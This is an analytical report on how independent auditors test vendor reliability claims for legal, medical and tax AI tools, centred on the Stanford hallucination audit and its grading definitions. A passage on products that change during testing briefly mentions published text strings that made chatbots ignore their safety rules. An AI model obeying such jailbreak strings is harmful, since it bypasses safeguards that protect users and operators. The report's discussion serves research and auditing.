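# Independent audits of reliability claims for specialized AI tools in law, medicine and tax

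## The products and what their vendors promise

A specialized AI tool is software built and sold for one profession. A lawyer, doctor or tax preparer types in a question, and the tool returns a written answer that cites court decisions, medical journals or sections of the tax code. The answer almost always comes from a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. The vendor typically takes a general-purpose model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, and connects it to a curated database. This connection is the main selling point, because vendors argue that professionals can rely on answers drawn from trusted sources. An independent audit is a test of that claim by people whom the vendor neither employs nor pays, and who can publish their results without its consent.

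The legal market is especially crowded. *Attorneys Are Blaming Legal AI* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) cites an industry map of generative AI products for lawyers that had 1,014 entries from 806 vendors in March 2026, up from 400 entries thirteen months earlier. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominated legal research long before AI, and both now sell AI assistants on top of their archives. Thomson Reuters also owns CoCounsel, which it acquired with the startup Casetext in August 2023. In medicine, OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI, AMBOSS and Doximity Ask answer clinicians' questions from published research or from an edited reference work. Tax has assistants for people who file their own returns, such as Intuit Assist and H&R Block's AI Tax Assist, and separate products for accountants.

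### How retrieval-augmented generation works

A language model on its own answers from whatever traces its training text has left, and an invented court case comes out looking much like a real one. Most specialized tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) against this problem. The software first fetches documents from a database, and the model then writes its answer from them. A typical system works like this:

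1. The user types a question, the query.
2. The software searches the database. It can match keywords, and it can also turn the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and look for documents whose numbers lie close by. According to Wellen (2024), in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations*, LexisNexis does both together.
3. The software ranks what it found and keeps a handful of passages. LexisNexis favors recent documents, authoritative courts, and cases with a good record in Shepard's, its service for tracking whether later courts have followed or overruled a decision.
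4. It pastes those passages, together with the question, into the prompt, which is the text that the model receives.
5. The model writes an answer with the passages in front of it.
6. The software attaches citations, usually as links to the documents. LexisNexis adds a check here that the cited cases are real.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led audit of legal research tools, gives a simple example of why retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) should help. If someone asks what year the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model with no database has to answer from its training, which is enough for a famous case. An obscure case may have appeared in the training text once or never, but the model can still give a plausible-looking year. A RAG system looks up the case and adds its record, including the date, to the prompt, so the model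 mostly just has to copy the date. The researchers compare this to the difference between a closed-book and an open-book exam.

There is some evidence that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which lets a model consult source documents, reduces fabrication. The Harvard Journal of Law & Technology describes a trial in which OpenAI's o1-preview, a general-purpose model from 2024, occasionally made up entire cases, while Vincent AI, a legal tool with RAG, did not.

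But errors can occur at every step. The database may hold no document that settles the question, perhaps because the point is new or the courts disagree. Search relies mostly on textual similarity, so it can return a passage that closely resembles the question but comes from the wrong state or from a decision that a later court overruled. The software may give the model an excerpt that leaves out the crucial exception. Magesh and colleagues add that the model may follow a general rule even when the passage in its prompt covers a special case, because it may have seen far more training text about the general rule. The model can also misread a passage or merge two rulings into one that no court made. And the citation can lead to a real document that does not support the sentence it is attached to.

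When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 case from Virginia, probably because the plaintiff's name was Luther and the short order used the word "judge" nine times. The answer also implied that a Judge Ellis had written the opinion, but Judge Brinkema wrote it. The opinion was hardly notable, since only one decision outside the case's own history ever cited it. A check that cited cases are real would presumably not have caught these errors.

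### No invented sources

Vendors make four different promises, often on a single marketing page: the tool invents no sources, its answers are correct, it does better than a general-purpose model, and a professional can safely rely on it.

The legal vendors began with bold promises that their tools would not invent sources. Casetext launched CoCounsel, built on GPT-4, in March 2023 and called it the world's first reliable AI legal assistant, according to the legal technology podcast LawNext (2023). Its marketing that year claimed that CoCounsel "does not make up facts" because the company had limited it to answering from known data sources or not answering at all. Magesh and colleagues also record Casetext's claim to be "eliminating" hallucinations, the usual term for a model's false inventions. On 25 October 2023 LexisNexis (2023) released Lexis+ AI, promising "hallucination-free linked legal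 citations." Thomson Reuters released AI-Assisted Research on Westlaw a few weeks later. In the company's *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, Erik Lindberg, a product director, described ChatGPT's plausible falsehoods and said, "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw." In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said on LawNext (2024) that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero."

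LexisNexis promised less than its slogan suggested. Wellen, a vice president of product management at the company, wrote in the original text of her May 2024 post that "our promise is not perfection" and that no generative AI tool could deliver 100% accuracy. The guarantee covered linked citations, which in effect meant that the linked document existed.

LexisNexis has nevertheless dropped the phrase "hallucination-free". In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, Damien Charlotin, who maintains a database of court filings that contain AI hallucinations, compared the live post with an archived copy. The title now says "Trustworthy" instead of "Hallucination-Free", and the opening paragraph, which repeated the launch slogan, is gone. The web address still contains the old words. Wellen's British edition of the post, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*,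 quotes the launch announcement but cuts "hallucination-free" from the quotation. In May 2025, Wellen's *No Surprises* said only that the product *reduces* hallucinations. The 2026 product page, LexisNexis' *Lexis+ with Protégé* (the new name for Lexis+ AI since February), doesn't use the phrase.

In May 2026, LexisNexis announced markers that flag any citation its software cannot find in the company's sources, whether a lawyer or an AI wrote it (LexisNexis, 2026). The company says only that the markers "confirm that a cited authority exists and is retrievable." They would not have flagged the Wilgarten citation, which existed and was retrievable.

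Some smaller vendors have also backed away from promising no hallucinations. LLRX reports that CourtAid claimed in December 2023 to be "eliminating the potential for misinformation and hallucination." The post was still online in 2026, but the company seems not to have repeated the claim. UnlikelyAI led with "hallucination-free" in mid-2025 and later removed it. Charlotin found little sign that Harvey, one of the earliest legal AI startups, ever made such a promise.

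Magesh and colleagues found that none of Casetext, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had published clear evidence for these statements. Harvey published a benchmark on hallucination in October 2024. Of the four promises, the one about citations looks the easiest to keep, since software can look up a citation before showing it. But Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI cited cases from 2025.

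### Correct answers

An answer can cite only real cases and still get the law wrong. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, made this point at the launch in November 2023, when he told LawSites (2023) that accuracy was a bigger problem than hallucination. Thomson Reuters' press round-up, *Legal Industry Reaction to AI-Assisted Research on Westlaw Precision*, quotes him as saying that solving hallucinations is "a pretty low bar to clear". At the same time, Lindberg was saying that the company could "quickly and reliably generate an answer to nuanced legal questions," and LexisNexis advertised "accurate and authoritative answers."

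The disclaimers got more explicit after the Stanford audit appeared in May 2024. That August, in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) asked readers to say "errors" instead of "hallucinations," because many people use the latter only for outright fabrication. He expected no product on the market to be error-free. Even if the error rate fell to 1%, he wrote, lawyers would still need to check every answer, since nobody can tell in advance which one is wrong.

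Vendors have offered some figures to support this promise. Thomson Reuters said that it tests AI-Assisted Research with hundreds of real research questions, which two lawyers grade. Practice Source reports the result as approximately 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it"; the Stanford group had measured 42% for the same tool on its own questions. LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, said in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* that the company's own data pointed to a much lower rate of hallucination than the researchers had found. The two Westlaw figures could both be correct if the questions and grading rules differed enough, but outsiders cannot check this from the percentages alone.

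The 2026 wording has shifted from correctness to traceability. On 20 August Thomson Reuters (2026) launched a new version of CoCounsel Legal and said that "every output remains grounded in verified, traceable legal authority." An answer can cite a traceable source and still be wrong about what the source means. The same release introduced Deep Research Verify, which checks whether a cited authority supports the statement it is cited for. This goes further than checking that the authority exists, and it targets an error that is harder to detect. The release includes no figure for how often the check fails.

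### Better than a general-purpose model

Casetext contrasted its product with general-purpose AI in 2023 with the words "unlike even the most advanced LLMs" (large language models), and vendors have made this comparison more prominently since. Two product heads at Thomson Reuters, Ashraf and Colbert (2026), wrote in March in *CoCounsel Legal, Reimagined. Fewer Steps. Bigger Outcomes* that general-purpose AI "stalls at the edges" of complex legal work. Their post includes no head-to-head test to support this. LexisNexis claims in *Legal teams need AI they can trust*, a sponsored message on the news site Axios, that most general-purpose tools struggle to produce legal work that survives scrutiny.

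The comparison has also become harder to make, because the specialized tools are built on general-purpose models. CoCounsel Legal now runs on software from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. LexisNexis blends models from several providers and also lets its customers use models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic directly. Any advantage the specialized tools still have must come from the database and the software around the model, and it may well be large. But Charlotin considers both specialized and off-the-shelf tools much better now than at the time of the Stanford study, so a lead measured over GPT-4 is weak evidence of the lead today.

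Doximity, a professional network for American doctors, offers an assistant called Doximity Ask. It retrieves from an index of millions of medical publications and specialty guidelines, which the company refreshes daily, and practicing physicians review some of its answers. On 15 July 2026 the company's head of medical AI reported in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026) that Doximity Ask had beaten OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on NOHARM, a test of how often AI recommendations could injure patients. The test has 1,100 clinical scenarios in ten specialties, and researchers led by physicians at Stanford and Harvard ran it. Mullie adds that specialized systems as a group did better than general ones. This is better evidence than the legal vendors above offer, since none of their claims comes with such a comparison,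 but Doximity is reporting a result that favors its own product.

### Safe to rely on

Ashraf and Colbert make the broadest and vaguest promise, calling CoCounsel's outputs "fiduciary-grade" and "the kind you can stake your reputation on." A fiduciary has a legal duty to put a client's interests first, so the term implies a strong commitment. Above the Law (2026) reported in June that a Thomson Reuters executive had described the rebuilt CoCounsel as a pivot to fiduciary-grade products. Canadian Lawyer's *Fiduciary-grade AI, built for Canadian law* lists four parts of the standard: curated content, privacy and security by design, credentialled experts doing the work, and outputs that a reader can trace to a source. All four describe how the company makes the product, and none sets a maximum error rate. LexisNexis's chief executive, Sean Fitzpatrick, similarly speaks of work that lawyers can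 "verify, defend and trust."

Lindberg's 2023 remarks told researchers to check the sources, and in August 2025 LexisNexis (2025) wrote that every linked citation "must be thoroughly vetted and verified" before a lawyer uses it. Together, these statements amount to a promise that the tool is a reliable place to start, which is much less than the headlines convey. Some users believe the headlines. LLRX describes an attorney who defended a faulty filing by quoting LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" paragraph to the court, which fined the attorney $3,500.

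In medicine, Mullie writes of helping physicians make "safer, more complete clinical decisions," and cites NOHARM and the deployment of Doximity's AI products in more than 150 health systems. The tax promises are more about saving time. Ashraf and Colbert say that one Thomson Reuters product takes over repetitive work on the standard US individual tax return, and that another, for sales tax, has been "reducing audit risk" since its first day. They give no figures for either.

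Most of what vendors publish to encourage reliance on their tools doesn't measure accuracy. LexisNexis cites two studies by Forrester Consulting that put the return on investment at 344% over three years for large law firms and 284% for corporate legal departments. Thomson Reuters points to a million users in 107 countries. These figures may be right, but tools with quite different error rates can save time and sell well.

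### Who runs the test

Thomson Reuters's 90% figure comes from the company's own test. An advantage of such tests is that only the vendor knows what its customers ask. But the vendor also writes the questions, hires the graders and can keep a poor score private.

Other tests are published under an outside organization's name but rely on the vendor's money or help. LexisNexis commissioned both Forrester studies. Dahn wrote in 2024 that Thomson Reuters was taking part in two consortium efforts to benchmark legal AI. Such help can be harmless, such as free accounts for the testers, or it can include influence over the questions or a right to withdraw before publication, so readers need to know which kind the vendor gave. Magesh and colleagues warn that vendor-driven audits of facial recognition and hiring software missed serious problems with accuracy and fairness.

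A vendor does not control an independent audit. The Stanford team's work meets this definition. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to its Westlaw tool and granted access only after the team had released its first results. Pfeifer complained that the researchers had never contacted LexisNexis. The lack of contact kept the company from influencing the findings, but also from pointing out any mistakes in the method beforehand. Independence does not guarantee that an audit's questions are fair.

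Other cases are less clear. Doximity calls NOHARM independent, and it may well be, but Mullie's post does not cover who paid for the study or how its team got access to Doximity Ask. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) recounts that the law firm Paul Weiss tested an AI product for nearly a year and a half. As a customer, the firm had good reason to want an honest answer, but it did not get "hard metrics" because checking the output took so much work that any gain in efficiency was difficult to measure.

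## Turning a promise into something measurable

An audit has to define what counts as an error before it can measure a tool's reliability, and much of the result depends on that definition. The Stanford-led audit of May 2024 reported that legal research tools hallucinated on at least 17% of its questions. In LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Pfeifer of LexisNexis responded in part that the researchers seemed to have "taken a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination." He was right, and under LexisNexis's own definition the same answers might have contained almost no hallucinations.

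### How the Stanford audit graded an answer

Magesh and colleagues graded each answer in two steps, starting with whether it was correct. One false statement made the whole answer incorrect, even if the statement hardly mattered to the question. If the tool declined to answer or gave only irrelevant information, the answer counted as a refusal. All other answers counted as correct.

Only correct answers went on to the next step, a check for groundedness. An answer is grounded if its key legal statements cite sources that support them and apply to the question. It is misgrounded if a cited source doesn't support the statement or doesn't apply, for example because it comes from the wrong state. It is ungrounded if a key statement has no citation.

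The researchers illustrate this with hypothetical answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The correct answer is yes, under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

| Reply | Correctness | Groundedness | Overall label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 case on police warnings | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
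| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No, there is no such right | Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Not graded | Incomplete |

The *Miranda* reply gets the harsher label, even though its legal conclusion is true, because it makes a false claim about *Miranda*. A lawyer who copied it into a brief would mislead the court. The reply with no citation gets a milder label because it makes no false claim and only lacks the authority a lawyer needs.

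Some of the smaller grading rules also affect the results. Ten of the audit's questions asked for a citation in the format of *The Bluebook*, the standard American citation manual. A reply that left out the court or was off by one year counted as incorrect and therefore as a hallucination. On questions that rested on a false premise, "I cannot find any information on this topic" counted as correct, while "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" counted as a refusal.

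"Grounded" has two meanings. Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it sticks to the documents the software retrieved, even if those documents are wrong or irrelevant. Magesh and colleagues use the word in a lawyer's sense, so they count an answer as misgrounded if it faithfully summarizes a case from the wrong jurisdiction. A vendor that advertises grounded answers could mean either.

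### "Hallucination-free" in a narrow sense

Two Thomson Reuters executives used "hallucination" in different ways. In December 2023 Lindberg defined hallucinations for Thomson Reuters as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false." Dahn made the company's "nearly zero" claim in February 2024, in a passage that LawNext later printed in full. He had been describing language models that make up cases, statutes and citations, and he concluded that with retrieval the company rarely saw an invented case or statute.

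A tool may cite a real case for the opposite of what the court decided. This is not a hallucination in Dahn's sense, because the case exists. It probably is one in Lindberg's sense, although "completely" leaves some room for an answer that is mostly right. Westlaw's tool made this kind of error with *Robers v. United States*. It reported that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money, but the Supreme Court had held the opposite.

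Magesh and colleagues print ten examples of hallucinations from Westlaw's tool. Only one involves an invented source, a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. The other nine misstate real law or real cases. The researchers chose the examples as illustrations, so the proportions don't show how common each type of error is. But they help explain how Dahn could report nearly zero hallucinations while the audit found them in a third of the same product's answers.

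LexisNexis's promise about *linked* citations was even narrower. Pfeifer told LawNext that a missing link means the company could not validate the citation against its own data. The software therefore excludes the most doubtful citations from the promise before anyone counts errors.

The answer about the fictional Judge Wilgarten shows how little such a promise covers. Lexis+ AI credited him with *Luther v. Locke*, a real order by a different judge. The link works, so the citation is "hallucination-free" as LexisNexis uses the phrase. The answer also passes Dahn's test, because no case name is made up. It fails Lindberg's test and the first step of the Stanford scheme, because Judge Wilgarten never wrote the opinion. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on both of the audit's questions about him, while GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, got both right. Magesh and colleagues point out that under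 the narrow definition, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would have a perfect record.

Lexis+ AI made a subtler error about the standard that courts apply to abortion restrictions. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned and that had a positive symbol in Shepard's. But it took its answer from a passage in *Reynolds* about an older case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. No automatic check of the citation would have caught the error.

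The researchers consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a reader can notice them only by opening the source, understanding it and comparing it with the answer. Dahn disagreed in August 2024 and sorted errors into three kinds: a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer, a wrong statement in an otherwise correct answer, and an answer that is wrong throughout. He rated the risk from the first two as low, because a researcher who reads the cited law will notice them. He also complained that a single error rate lumps all three together and ignores the value of a long, mostly correct answer.

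The disagreement is largely about how lawyers behave. Dahn is mostly right about wrong references if lawyers read every cited case, but Magesh and colleagues are right if lawyers skim and trust the link. Dahn concedes that when an answer is wrong throughout, reading the cited sources does not always reveal it. He calls such answers quite rare in the company's testing but gives no figure for any of the three kinds, so readers can't use his distinction to judge a product.

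### Out of how many?

A hallucination rate depends as much on its denominator as on the definition of hallucination. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, each hallucinated on 34 of the audit's 202 questions, or 17%. But Ask Practical Law AI searches only a library of how-to guides, checklists and articles, and gave no usable answer to most questions. The table uses the researchers' counts from spring 2024, and its last column leaves incomplete responses out of the denominator.

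| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Share of all questions | Share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 | 37 | 34 | 17% | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 | 128 | 34 | 17% | 46% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 | 51 | 66 | 33% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 98 | 17 | 87 | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of all questions. But nearly half of the answers Ask Practical Law AI gave contained a hallucination, about the same as GPT-4 and more than twice the rate of Lexis+ AI. This fits the researchers' summary of the first version of the study, which LawNext quotes. Magesh and colleagues put the share of incomplete answers from Ask Practical Law AI at 62% in their text, but their counts and the chart in the preprint, *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, give 63%.

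The percentages in the last column are slightly too high because "incomplete" covers refusals and also correct answers without a citation, which should count as answers. The published counts do not separate the two.

Both denominators are useful, but for different purposes. The share of all questions describes how often a tool misleads someone over a month of use. A lawyer reading an answer cares more about the share of answered questions, because the tool's refusals elsewhere don't make that answer more likely to be correct. The share of all questions is also easy to game, since a tool that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

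The same problem affects claims of accuracy. From the grades for Westlaw's tool, one could honestly report three different rates:

- 42%, if every question counts and only correct, supported answers succeed
- 56%, if incomplete responses drop out
- 67%, if any response without a hallucination succeeds, refusals included

Dahn published his figure of approximately 90% on a Thomson Reuters blog without defining an accurate answer. None of the three ways of counting reaches 90%, so the counting method alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Dahn suspects the gap comes from the questions, some of which he says the company rarely or never sees from customers.

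### Longer answers

Because one false statement is enough to fail an answer, longer answers are more likely to fail. If a fraction *p* of a tool's statements are false and errors are independent, an answer with *n* statements contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the same 2% error rate per statement, an answer with seven statements has a 13% chance of failing, and one with fourteen has a 25% chance.

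Excluding refusals, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues mention length as one reason for Westlaw's high failure rate but do not estimate its effect. By a rough calculation, if Westlaw's tool had made mistakes at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, its longer answers would have raised the share of failed answers from 21% to about 31%. The actual share was 44%, so length explains less than half of the difference. It explains even less if mistakes cluster, as they probably do when one badly chosen document causes errors in several sentences. Length also can't explain the 46% failure rate of Ask Practical Law AI, which wrote the shortest answers.

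An auditor could grade each statement instead of each answer. This would remove the penalty for length, but twenty harmless sentences could then dilute the effect of one disastrous sentence on the score. A lawyer who has to check everything anyway also spends more time on a longer answer.

### Hallucination as a failure of legal warrant

The computer scientists Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Position* that a legal hallucination is a claim that the law does not license, whether or not the claim cites a real source. They call this license "legal warrant" and define it as a relation between a claim, an authority (a statute, rule or decision) and a context, which includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. A claim has warrant if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in this context, is current, and has the legal force that the answer implies. A dissenting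 opinion, for instance, cannot support a statement of binding law.

In the main example, a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A tool might say yes and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which sets a 30-day limit. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The cited rule is real, it is about appeal deadlines, and the tool quotes it correctly, but a user who believes the answer on day 40 might give up an appeal that is still open.

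The proposal applies only to *consequential* claims, meaning those whose truth could change what the user does. Each claim gets a risk weight in advance, so that a wrong deadline counts for more than a wrong background detail. The error score is the total weight of the unwarranted claims divided by the total weight of all claims.

Taranukhin and Shwartz also grade how the system handles a question. Depending on the facts, it should answer, narrow the claim, ask for missing information, warn, correct a false premise or decline. A blanket refusal fails if the system could safely have said something useful. An answer that states an unsupported deadline as settled law gets no credit for handling, even if the rest is helpful.

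The evidence for this is thin so far. The pilot had six questions with three answers each, and its authors wrote all 18 answers. For each question, one answer applied a default rule, another refused, and the third gave only what the law supported. Every answer passed the checks for real and relevant sources, but the default answer lacked warrant for five of the six questions, and all six refusals failed on how they handled the question. The authors designed the answers to fail in these ways, so the pilot shows that the labels can be applied but does not measure how often real products fail. No two graders independently labeled the same answers, so the pilot also does not show whether two lawyers would agree about warrant.

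The new test may also not have changed the Stanford results. Taranukhin and Shwartz compare it mainly with two benchmarks, LegalHalBench and CitaLaw, which check whether cited statutes exist and are relevant, or whether a citation matches its sentence. The Stanford scheme is stricter than these benchmarks. Its graders would have marked the 30-day answer incorrect because it is false for this user, and they counted inapplicable and overruled authority against a tool. The other four failed default answers also contain statements that are false or at least unsupported, and two of them closely resemble errors from the Stanford audit.

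The Stanford rules and the warrant test differ most clearly when a tenant asks how many days they have to file a claim over broken heating but doesn't say where they live. The best reply in the pilot is to explain that deadlines vary and ask for the location. Under the Stanford rules, this would probably count as incomplete because it gives no deadline and cites nothing. The warrant test seems better here, at least for products aimed at the public, because treating a sensible clarifying question like a refusal encourages guessing.

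Grading by warrant would also be expensive. The paper estimates 125 to 250 expert hours for 250 questions, and says hard questions may take longer. It also says the case for the new test would weaken if warrant scores on real systems rarely changed the verdict of the simpler measures. It proposes a next study with 20 to 50 questions and several public systems. Until someone runs that study, the idea is more useful as a checklist than as a replacement for the Stanford categories.

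### Why medicine and tax need other definitions

The Stanford scheme mostly penalizes false statements. An answer that leaves out something important still counts as correct if it contains no false statement, and as accurate if its citations also hold up. This is tolerable in legal research, where the lawyer is supposed to keep reading, although omissions can be hard to tell from falsehoods even there. Lexis+ AI once described a Missouri ban on unauthorized camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, but did not mention that the court in *Byrd* had struck the law down. The graders called this a hallucination, but they could just as well have called it an error of omission.

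In medicine, an omission can do as much harm as an error. Methotrexate, a common treatment for rheumatoid arthritis, can cause severe birth defects. Suppose a doctor asks how to treat a 30-year-old woman with the disease, and a tool recommends methotrexate, gives the right dose and cites a real guideline, but doesn't mention pregnancy. Under the Stanford rules, the answer would count as accurate because every sentence is true and has a source, even though it could put the patient in danger.

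To count omissions, an auditor has to list in advance what a complete answer must contain, and doctors will disagree about some items. Counting omissions also rewards longer answers, which works against the penalty for length. A clinical audit has to measure both omissions and false statements, because otherwise a tool could get the best score by saying little or by including everything.

An audit also has to measure the severity of errors. Patients take methotrexate for arthritis once a week, and taking it every day can be fatal. A yes/no count treats an answer that says "daily" the same as one that gives the wrong publication year for the guideline, though only the first endangers the patient. NOHARM, the test that Doximity advertises, measures how often a recommendation could injure a patient. Severity is harder to grade than truth, since it depends on the patient and on whether the doctor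 or pharmacist would catch the mistake. But Dahn's complaint about percentages that ignore harm applies more strongly to medicine than to law.

Reliability is easier to measure in tax. A person preparing a return wants to know the tax owed or the refund due, and an assistant can explain the rules with flawless citations and still put an amount on the wrong line. The natural definition of an error is therefore a wrong total. A grader can check the total against a correctly prepared return, which also reveals omissions, because a forgotten credit changes the total.

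Marking the total only as right or wrong doesn't show the size or direction of an error. Forgetting a $2,000 deduction costs someone in the 22% tax bracket $440, while forgetting a $2,000 credit can cost the full $2,000. People who pay too much may never find out, and people who pay too little may owe interest and penalties. Two mistakes can also cancel out, leaving a correct total on a return that contains errors.

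Small error rates add up over a long tax return, as they do over a long legal answer. If a tool got each of 50 independent entries right 99% of the time, and any wrong entry spoiled the total, only about 60% of its returns would be correct. An auditor therefore has to say whether a return must be exact to the dollar to pass or only close. When accountants ask what the law says about a transaction, there is often no sum to check, so the Stanford scheme fits better.

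## Getting access to the product

After auditors define what counts as an error, they need access to the product, which can be the hardest part of auditing a specialized tool. General-purpose models are easier to test because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send questions and collect the answers. A tester with a credit card can gather thousands of answers in a day.

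An auditor of a specialized tool first needs an account, which the vendor may sell only to certain customers or at a price that few researchers can pay. Steven Lerner, who covers legal technology for Law360 Pulse, has written about "exorbitant subscription fees" in this market. The auditor also needs permission to test the product, because the contract may restrict how customers use it, and the right to publish the results. The test requires a practical way to send many questions, which the vendor can prevent by banning automated use. Finally, the product has to stay the same during the test, but the vendor can change it at any time without notice.

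### The Westlaw dispute

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford could not get access to one of the main products they wanted to test in their 2024 audit of legal research tools. Thomson Reuters was selling AI-Assisted Research on Westlaw to law firms but not to universities, and the researchers report that the company turned down three requests for access. They tested Ask Practical Law AI instead because universities could already use it on the same platform.

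The researchers registered their questions on 22 March 2024 and finished running them on Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 on 22 April. Price (2024) reported the first results in *New Findings* on 23 May and added a statement from Thomson Reuters the next day. The company said that the researchers had used Practical Law to look up primary law, meaning statutes and court decisions, "which is not its intended use." It called AI-Assisted Research "the right tool for this work" and said it had now given the team access. The statement did not mention the three refusals.

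The researchers ran their questions on the Westlaw tool from 23 to 27 May and had published an updated version of their study by 30 May. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford HAI Tests Westlaw, But The GenAI Results Look Worse!* (2024) reported that the Westlaw tool had hallucinated more often than the product the researchers had first tested in its place.

Thomson Reuters and the researchers disagree about when the company gave them access to the Westlaw tool. Emily Colbert, the executive in charge of Practical Law, wrote on a company blog that the researchers had offered an advance copy a few days before publication, and that the company then pointed them to the tool and provided access. Magesh and colleagues say that access came after the first release. Since the Westlaw test began on the day of Price's report, the two accounts probably differ by only a few days. Either way, the earlier requests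 had failed.

The first version of the Stanford paper disclosed the access problem on page 9. Artificial Lawyer's *The GenAI TR/Lexis Study* (2024) quotes the passage, which described AI-Assisted Research as "not yet generally available" and said that Thomson Reuters had denied "multiple requests" for access. 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools* (2024) argues that the disclosure belonged at the front. The post adds that Thomson Reuters had withheld the tool from all academic institutions, not only Stanford, and suggests that the team may have published early to pressure the company.

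The complaint about page 9 seems fair. For about a week, readers saw the main LexisNexis research assistant compared with a Thomson Reuters product built for a different purpose. The researchers had some excuse, because Thomson Reuters advertised Practical Law as helping attorneys "deliver accurate answers quickly and confidently" in all major practice areas. The suspicion about motives is a guess. But if the team had waited for permission, Thomson Reuters would have decided whether the public learned anything about its products, and it gave access only once it had unflattering results to answer.

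The episode also shows why a subscriber's own trial can't replace an audit. When asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case, Ask Practical Law AI had failed to point out that she joined the majority. LawNext reports that Greg Lambert, of the law firm Jackson Walker, put the question to Westlaw's tool, which correctly replied that she had not dissented. On all 202 questions, Westlaw's tool gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI but also about twice as many hallucinations, which Lambert's single question did not reveal.

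### Copying and pasting

The researchers sent their questions to GPT-4 through its API. For the three legal tools, they pasted each question into the chat window by hand and started a new conversation every time. A single pass through the questions on all three tools took 606 rounds of pasting and saving. LexisNexis's terms of service at the time prohibited programmatic access, so using a script would have violated them.

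Magesh and colleagues say they used only 202 questions because they had no API access and because lawyers had to check each answer and its citations by hand. An API would have removed the first limit, but the audit would still have required the manual checking.

API access would also have made it easier to ask each question more than once. These tools can give different answers to the same question, and the Stanford results count only one answer per question for each tool, so they don't show whether a tool that got a question wrong would do so consistently. The benchmarking company Vals AI, which tested legal research tools in 2025 with the vendors' cooperation, had API access to all but one of the participating products. According to Vals AI's *VLAIR*, the company sent each question to each product at least three times.

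### Products that change during the test

Magesh and colleagues noticed that the tools' answers, particularly those of Lexis+ AI, changed during the study. They could not tell whether LexisNexis had changed its software or its supplier had changed the underlying model. So the 17% hallucination rate for Lexis+ AI may be an average over several versions of the product.

In late April, soon after the study's last question, LexisNexis released a second generation of the tool. Pfeifer told LawNext that it addressed many of the problems in the study, and promised "week over week improvements" in the months ahead. That may have been true of the new version, but checking would have required repeating all the pasting and grading, and by his account the product would have changed again before that work was finished. In its coverage of the access dispute, Artificial Lawyer wrote that a reviewer at some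 point "just has to get on with it."

Vendors can also correct a tool's answers to the test questions without making it more reliable on other questions. Outsiders can only test these tools by sending questions to the vendor's servers, where the vendor can read them. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an earlier case, in which researchers published strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safety rules. One of those researchers said that companies like OpenAI had blocked the published strings, but that many other strings still worked. Magesh and colleagues therefore released only a random half of their questions and answers and kept the rest for future tests.

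Cooperation with vendors does not solve the timing problem. Vals AI collected its answers in the first three weeks of July 2025 and published on 16 October. The same day, Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* predicted that vendors would complain about the gap. That complaint would be fair, although the delay was the same for every participant and so affected comparisons between products less than absolute scores.

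Even without the vendor's help, a tester can reduce the damage by running all the questions within a few days, as Stanford did with Westlaw, and can repeat some of the first questions at the end to check whether the answers have changed.

### Testing by invitation

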